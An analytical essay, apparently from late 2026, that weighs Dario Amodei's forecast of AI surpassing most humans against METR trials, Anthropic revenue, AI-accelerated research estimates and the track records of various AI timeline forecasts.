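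METR thinks both figures are probably too low. Some programmers refused to join the study because they might have to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The tasks AI helps with most were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but that the trial could no longer measure by how much. It then began redesigning the trial.

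The refusals suggest that many programmers had come to depend on the tools, though this is an unusual kind of evidence. The earlier trial shows that they could have been mistaken about how useful the tools were, but it seems unlikely that they were all still mistaken a year later, with much better models.

Patel had raised the original trial with Amodei and asked, more broadly, why there was no flood of new software if AI makes programmers so much more productive. Amodei answered that Anthropic is under such commercial pressure that "there is zero time for feeling like we're productive when we're not", and that it sees the results every few months when it launches a model. This is a fair point about Anthropic's overall output, but it doesn't show how much of that output is due to AI, since the company was also hiring people and buying computing power.

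### What revenue can show

Revenue is harder to inflate than a test score, because people rarely keep paying for a tool that doesn't help them. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had gone from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. He said it had added another few billion in January 2026. He guessed that the growth curve would "bend somewhat" during the year, since revenue can't outgrow the economy.

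Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to a securities filing cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Revenue grew 47 percent that quarter, after growing 144 percent the quarter before. Over a year, it would grow a little under fivefold at the 47 percent rate and about 35-fold at the 144 percent rate.

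Amodei's tenfold growth continued for another year before the growth rate changed. The growth over the whole period is strong evidence that AI is useful to a rapidly increasing number of people and companies, which skeptics in early 2026 often doubted.

Revenue is much weaker as a measure of ability. It is the number of customers times how much each one uses times the price, and none of these measures what a model can do. If Anthropic's models didn't improve for a year but twice as many companies used them, its revenue would double. Its revenue would also rise if customers switched from OpenAI, though AI as a whole would be no better.

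However, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. A company that charges a tenth as much for the same work must sell ten times as much to earn the same revenue. Stewart also reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

Quarterly revenue tracks AI capability only loosely. Anthropic's sales growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when Amodei thought AI progress had sped up drastically.

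Revenue also doesn't show how close AI is to human level. Patel put the world's wage bill at upwards of $50 trillion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year, or about 0.14 percent of that. The comparison understates how much work AI does, because AI costs far less than a person for the same task. Still, today's sales are far below those of an economy in which AI is better than most people at most things.

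### Slow adoption or missing abilities?

Amodei explains that gap by saying that AI's capabilities and its spread through the economy both grow exponentially, but the spread lags behind. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not infinitely fast.

His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Individual developers and startups start using it almost at once. A large food company takes many months longer. Its lawyers have to approve the tool, which also has to pass security checks. Then the executives have to explain to the people two levels below them why it is worth $50 million and how 3,000 developers will get it. The startups and the food company could all use the same model, so the delay can't come from the model's abilities.

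Patel called this sort of explanation "cope", saying that people blame slow adoption when a model can't do something. He thinks AI should be easier to bring into a company than a new employee. It can read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and every copy can share what the others have learned. Hiring a person also means taking a risk on someone unknown, while a company that has vetted one AI model can have as many copies as it wants. Since companies still hire people, he argued, there must be something that people can do and AI can't.

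Patel thinks language models lack the ability to learn on the job. He has tried for years to use them for simple text tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He said they do "a seven-out-of-ten job", but he can't help them improve the way he could with an employee. A human video editor spends months learning what Patel and his audience like.

Amodei thinks that a model can get much of this from reading. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads it at the start of the task. Patel replied that programming is special because the code serves as a written memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs have anything like it. Amodei said there was a good chance that models would learn on the job within a year or two, but that most of the economic effect wouldn't depend on it. He added that models also have to become much more reliable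 at operating a computer, where their score on one benchmark had climbed from about 15 percent to 65–70 percent in a year and a quarter.

Epoch AI's trial helps settle this dispute because it removed most of the obstacles to adoption. Nobody had to approve a budget, and the testers gave each model an account, the files and the background information. The models still fell short of the employee standard, so slow adoption isn't the whole problem, and Patel is right, at least for this kind of work, that ability is missing. The chart-making task also supports him, because Epoch AI began using a model for it once one could do it.

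But Epoch AI is a small research group that studies AI, a very different employer from the food company. In a large company, there could easily be work that AI has been able to do for a year but that nobody has given it. Both explanations are probably true, in proportions that vary by job. The lag is therefore a poor defense of the forecast unless someone has checked that the model can do the job in question.

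### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies face fewer of these obstacles than other companies. They build the models, employ people who know how to use them, and have a strong incentive to adopt them quickly. Amodei expects this to produce a feedback loop in which AI helps build a better model, which then helps more with the next one.

In February Amodei guessed that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by 15–20 percent, compared with about 5 percent six months earlier. He expected the effect to keep snowballing. Patel asked why the company with the best coding model didn't then pull away from the others. Amodei said the effect had been too small to notice until recently, and that competitors also had good coding models.

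He also mentioned Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science that limits how much such help can achieve. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes half of the work four times as fast, the work as a whole goes 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the whole would go only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before.

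This helps explain why Anthropic calculated an overall speedup of less than twofold from Claude Mythos Preview, although its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. For the system card, Anthropic also asked 18 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. The sample was very small, and METR's trial showed how wrong people can be about their own productivity. But these employees used the model every day, and most evidently didn't think it could do a junior colleague's job.

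The most thorough outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

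METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the pace as about twice that of a year earlier, which is roughly right, though METR compared it with a 19-month period.

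The main estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The baseline may also make the recent rate look faster, because it begins before the first reasoning models, when scores across the industry were rising more slowly.

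Anthropic could have sped up for reasons other than AI, so METR had to estimate AI's share of the speedup. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, which means AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Eight months earlier, Amodei guessed that this factor was less than 1.2. Both figures are guesses, made by different people using different methods, but they point to a snowball of roughly the kind he described.

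Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and list what was missing, and it says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR is credible, and its estimate is more persuasive than Anthropic's own would be.

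Anthropic was more cautious in public than in its private report. In August it wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private report and considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless for a quantity this uncertain, so "about two" would have been a more natural summary.

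Patel's question about the missing lead still has some merit. If AI had doubled only Anthropic's pace, the company should have been pulling ahead. Yet in October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 169 on Epoch AI's index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart. At 14 points a year, Google's three-point deficit is less than three months of progress. Perhaps the other companies have sped up about as much, or perhaps Anthropic's best models weren't public. The simplest explanation may be that the speedup is real but too recent to have produced a lead.

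METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took this as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, AI could be improving itself without much human help in less than a year. However, METR's estimate concerns tasks with clear specifications, and part of research is deciding what to specify. The models did badly at this in Epoch AI's trial, where they reused old ideas and couldn't tell which findings mattered. If AI keeps getting faster at running experiments but not at choosing them, Amdahl's law implies that choosing them will take up a growing share of the time and eventually limit how fast research can go.

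## Forecasts, their track record and the step from trend to date

Putting a date on Amodei's forecast requires knowing how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving, and how capable it has to become, with the current and required levels measured in the same unit. METR's time horizons provide the current level and the rate of improvement for software tasks. The required level is a matter of judgment, and forecasters who agree about the trend can still differ by years because they choose different levels.

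### From 12 hours to a working month

One common threshold is a working month, or about 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so the distance left was

log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings

At four months per doubling, that takes about 15 months. At seven months, it takes 27.

Both figures are for tasks that the model completes half the time. At an 80 percent success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon was about 70 minutes, which leaves 7.2 doublings. The kind of work matters more than the success rate. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use than in software, which adds between 5.3 and 6.6 doublings, or roughly two to four more years.

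| Threshold | Doublings from February 2026 | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of software work, 50% success | 3.8 | May 2027 | May 2028 |
| One month of software work, 80% success | 7.2 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| One month of work in a field 40 times behind | 9.1 | March 2029 | June 2031 |
| One month of work in a field 100 times behind | 10.4 | August 2029 | March 2032 |

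The growth rate matters more when the threshold is further away. The two dates are a year apart in the top row and more than two and a half years apart in the bottom row. The dates in the bottom rows also rest on the assumptions that the slower field improves as fast as software and that the gap is still as wide as when METR measured it.

The four-month column has been accurate so far. By September the best models could finish software tasks that take a person a working week, as it projected.

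### A month of software and "most things"

In the LessWrong discussion *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, one commenter compared a month-long software task to what a smart intern might do in the first month, and argued that if AI could do that, AGI within a few years would become much more plausible. Another commenter agreed, but pointed out that the time to AGI is then the wait for month-long tasks plus the "few years" after that. Assuming about two years for each gave 2029.

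METR's trend covers only the first wait. Nobody has a comparable trend for the second, so the "few years" is a guess.

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks AI can handle, while Amodei's "most things" refers to the range of tasks. Many jobs contain hardly any month-long tasks. A receptionist or nurse does hundreds of short tasks a month, many of which depend on dealing with people or knowing the workplace. A model could therefore pass the one-month mark in software and still fail at much of this work. It could also do most of an office job without reaching a one-month horizon.

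Even for programming alone, nobody knows which horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It calls this milestone the "automated coder". The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had assumed the milestone would require an 80 percent horizon of three years. After seeing Opus 4.6, he cut the requirement to one year. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

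### Amodei's probabilities

In *We are near the end of the exponential*, his February interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei put the chance of a country of geniuses in a data center within ten years at 90 percent. He assigned about 5 percent to upheavals that would delay everything, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories, and another 5 percent to his doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify. He expected AI to do software engineering end to end in one or two years.

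Amodei gave his shorter estimate for the full threshold later, when Patel asked how soon he would have no preference between a human video editor who had worked for him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei thought this would require the country of geniuses. He had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would arrive in one to two years, or maybe one to three, which means between early 2027 and early 2029.

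The two estimates are compatible. If the chance of success is the same every year and the cumulative chance reaches 50 percent after three years, it reaches 1 − 0.5^(10/3), or about 90 percent, after ten. But the estimates deserve different amounts of trust. Amodei called the ten-year forecast a "super safe bet" and the shorter one a hunch, and his New Delhi speech relies mainly on the shorter one.

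Patel asked why Anthropic didn't buy far more computing power if Amodei believed this. Amodei answered that he has to order it a year or two ahead. Suppose he assumed that revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, reaching $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and ordered computing power to match. If revenue came to $800 billion instead, Anthropic would go bankrupt. He said he was less sure about adoption than about the technology, and that trillions in revenue might follow the country of geniuses by one year, two or, less plausibly, five. This is a reasonable answer, but it means we can't tell from Anthropic's spending how strongly he believes the forecast.

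### His earlier predictions

Amodei has been making dated predictions for long enough that some have come due.

| Made | Prediction | Due | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | In an hour's conversation, a model seems like a generally well-educated person | "two or three years" | Came true, in Patel's judgment |
| 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | No deadline | Not here yet |
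| March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of the code | June to September 2025 | Late, and true only at some companies |
| March 2025 | AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code | March 2026 | Not true in general |
| March 2025 | Models match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and can do any remote work | 2027 to 2029 | Open |
| February 2026 | AI does software engineering from end to end | 2027 to 2028 | Open |

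The 2023 prediction, from an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, is Amodei's clearest success. Patel told him in February that he had been right, but was unsatisfied because he had expected a system that could hold such a conversation to automate large parts of white-collar work, and it hadn't. Similarly, AI could surpass most people at most things on some reasonable test, as the New Delhi forecast predicts, and still change less than that phrase suggests.

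The 2024 prediction comes from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which introduced both "powerful AI" and the country of geniuses. An "as early as" date is the optimistic end of a range, so missing it wouldn't really prove the prediction wrong. In February 2026 Amodei remembered the prediction as firmer than it was, telling Patel he had said "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027". AI now meets part of the essay's definition of powerful AI, which includes proving unsolved mathematical theorems as an example. In November Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with some guidance from the mathematician Levent Alpöge. The definition also requires AI to be better than the most capable people at everything a remote worker does, but in July the best result on the Remote Labor Index was 15.8 percent.

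In early 2025 Amodei gave a testable date, "almost certainly no later than 2030". That March he said he was 70 or 80 percent confident in a timeline of two to four years. He also said people would spend the next ten years laughing at him if AI progress stopped instead.

### The 90 percent of code

The most disputed prediction comes from the same event in March 2025. Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure.

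Amodei did not say whose code his prediction covered. If he meant all the code in the world, the prediction failed badly. After six months, The Information asked Claude to grade it and Claude gave it an F, though a chatbot has no special knowledge of how much code AI writes.

Amodei has defended the prediction as holding at Anthropic and some of its customers. In an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90 percent of all the company's code, Amodei said it was "on many teams", but not uniformly.

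*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examined the claim a little over seven months after the prediction. Its author, who had talked privately with Anthropic employees, thought that a minority of teams had reached about 90 percent, while the company average was more like 50 percent. These figures count merged code, meaning code that goes into a shared project. With scripts run once and thrown away included, the share was probably closer to 90 percent. The author guessed that the prediction would come true at Anthropic 9 to 15 months after it was made, between December 2025 and June 2026.

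Amodei's weaker prediction about AI writing code seems about right. In February 2026 he told Patel that it had come true at Anthropic and for many people who used its models. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the prediction on its first anniversary. Its writer had saved the prediction expecting to laugh at it, but concluded that Amodei was wrong only in being too facile. The stronger prediction, that AI would write essentially all code by March 2026, has done worse. In June Amodei wrote that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies", which is well short of that.

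If Amodei's best guess was the middle of his three-to-six-month range, the change therefore took roughly two to three times as long at Anthropic as he predicted. With a similar error, his one-to-three-year hunch would become two to nine years. One prediction is too few to judge how accurate a forecaster is, but it is a reason to use a wider range than his.

AI writing 90 percent of code is also a smaller change than it sounds. Patel pointed out that compilers (programs that turn a programmer's code into instructions a chip can run) already write all of the final software in one sense, and programmers still have jobs. The Redwood author guessed that engineers at 90 percent would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it so easy to produce code of little value. Amodei agreed with Patel that it was "a very weak criterion" and described a series of stronger ones. AI might go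 on to write all the code, then do 90 percent of engineers' tasks from end to end, then all of today's tasks. He would expect demand for software engineers to fall by 90 percent only after that.

### How other forecasters have done

Some forecasts have instead been too low. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. In a February follow-up on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra raised the prediction to more than 100 hours for the same sort of software tasks. If the horizon was 40 hours in September and doubles about every four months, it will be near 80 hours at the end of December, far above the January range but a little below the February prediction.

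The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. In April 2026 it estimated that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the estimate to 70 to 90 percent. The group calculated that at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario has done well for one that many readers considered extreme, though the group graded its own work. Its errors include the forecast that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

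### If the doubling time changes

All the dates in the table above assume a constant doubling time. AI could shorten it by speeding up research, and shortages of money, chips or electricity could lengthen it.

Whether doublings speed up or slow down hardly affects the date for software, but it affects the date for a field that is far behind more than anything else does. Suppose a doubling takes four months now and each one takes 10 percent less time than the last. The 3.8 doublings to a month of software work would then take 13 months instead of 15, and the 10.4 doublings in the bottom row would take 27 months instead of 42. If each doubling took 10 percent longer than the last, those 10.4 doublings would take 68 months.

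If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months in total, so the time horizon would become infinite in mid-2029. A parameter that can make a forecast infinite is very hard to estimate from a few years of data. In the AI Futures Project's main model, changing a parameter of this kind can by itself move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

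Thomas Kwa, who also led METR's original time-horizon study, wrote that note to show how much a simpler model can explain. His model has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Project's has 33, and it doesn't use time horizons. Its main equation is

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

R is research output, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI does half the tasks, researchers can put twice as much effort into each remaining task, so L is divided by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ are below 1 because doubling effort or compute less than doubles output. More research makes AI's software more efficient, which raises f along an S-curve and speeds up research further.

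In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.2 and ζ is about 0.7. Raising f from 50 to 99 percent then multiplies the human effort per task by 50 but research output by only about 2.3. In the model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and three years of that growth multiply output by about seven. A slowdown in compute could therefore delay research a great deal even as AI took over most of the tasks.

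Kwa's model includes such a slowdown. Compute growth falls to twofold a year in 2030 and keeps falling. The number of researchers doubles every year until 2029, then grows by 10 percent a year. He also assumes that AI never does quite all the work. Even so, the model's median date for AI to do more than 99 percent of AI research and development is in 2032. If software became much harder to improve as it got better, the date would move to about 2034. A date after 2036 would also require unusually slow automation.

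Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict that AI surpasses human AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. But he spent only about 15 hours on his own model and describes its inputs as educated guesses, taken from other models and asking around. He also doubts that anyone can test it on past data, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

### November's shorter forecasts

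METR's October report on Anthropic implies that AI now makes the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is hard to reconcile with Kwa's model. With α at about 0.2, AI would have to do about 92 percent of research tasks to produce that speedup, whereas Kwa had assumed 25 to 50 percent in January. Perhaps automation is much further along than he thought, or human effort matters more than he assumed, or METR's estimate is too high.

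The AI Futures Project's model did no better. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November below 4 percent. They then shortened their forecasts sharply and named METR's report as the biggest single reason.

| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Forecast |
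|---|---|---|---|
| METR (Kwa's model) | February 2026 | AI does over 99% of AI research and development | Median in 2032 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Country of geniuses in a data center | 50/50 within one to three years |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median in mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland) | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median in mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
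| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The last milestone is far more demanding than the New Delhi forecast, which was only that AI would surpass most humans at most things. When Amodei spoke, his hunch was for a date several years earlier than the one METR's model gave. By November, some independent forecasters expected even more capable AI than he had, and expected it sooner.

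The November forecasts depend heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3 instead of about two. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of there being an AI in 2027 that can take over AI research at somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. According to Mowshowitz, even Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

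Agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, programmers' speed and company revenue, had given him nearly the same date for the automated coder. For the method based on speed, he estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it, and that this gain doubled every five months. He thought full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speedup, a gain of 19, which is 4.2 doublings or about 21 months away. That gives a date around May 2028.

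But he chose the inputs for all three methods himself, and the group acknowledged that its members may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views. He also chose his five-month figure partly as a concession to two other forecasters, one of them his colleague Eli Lifland. The people who build these models read and advise one another, and most of them already took the prospect of rapid AI progress seriously.

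Not all forecasters revised their estimates as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written before METR's report, puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent, up from about 15. It also predicts much faster progress on software tasks that are easy to check, with horizons of years or even decades by the end of 2026. If that is right, AI could reach a very long horizon on such tasks and there would still be a good chance that it couldn't do research on its own two years later.

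The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, though Amodei has been asking for a slowdown since September. If one succeeded, the dates would be wrong, but that would not show that the reasoning behind them was wrong.

### Does Amodei profit from the forecast?

A chief executive who says that his product will soon outperform most people is also advertising it. This objection to Amodei's forecast has become stronger since he made it in New Delhi, because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and investors will pay more for them if they believe him. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reported in November that he had predicted in a video for investors that AI would eliminate cancer and Alzheimer's within a decade.

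One reply is that the main data are public, so anyone can start from METR's 12 hours, choose a doubling time and get the dates in the table above without trusting Amodei. Lifland and his colleagues expect AI to arrive at least as soon as Amodei expects it to, and they want companies to pause AI development.

He has also used the forecast to argue for rules that would bind his own company, including a government power to block its models. An executive who only wanted to sell more AI would probably not ask for this. But Anthropic may be able to afford mandatory testing more easily than a small competitor could, and customers can also read a warning that a product is dangerous as a sign that it is powerful. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) pointed out the tension between his calls for a slowdown and his company's pace.

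His interest matters most where outsiders can't check what he says, as with his claim about the share of code that AI writes at Anthropic. The Redwood author concluded that Amodei's offhand statements deserve little trust, even on simple factual questions, and that Anthropic's precise claims in official documents deserve much more. Outsiders also can't check his statement that skills already carry over from verifiable tasks to others. The "most things" part of his forecast depends on that statement, so it is the part to discount most.
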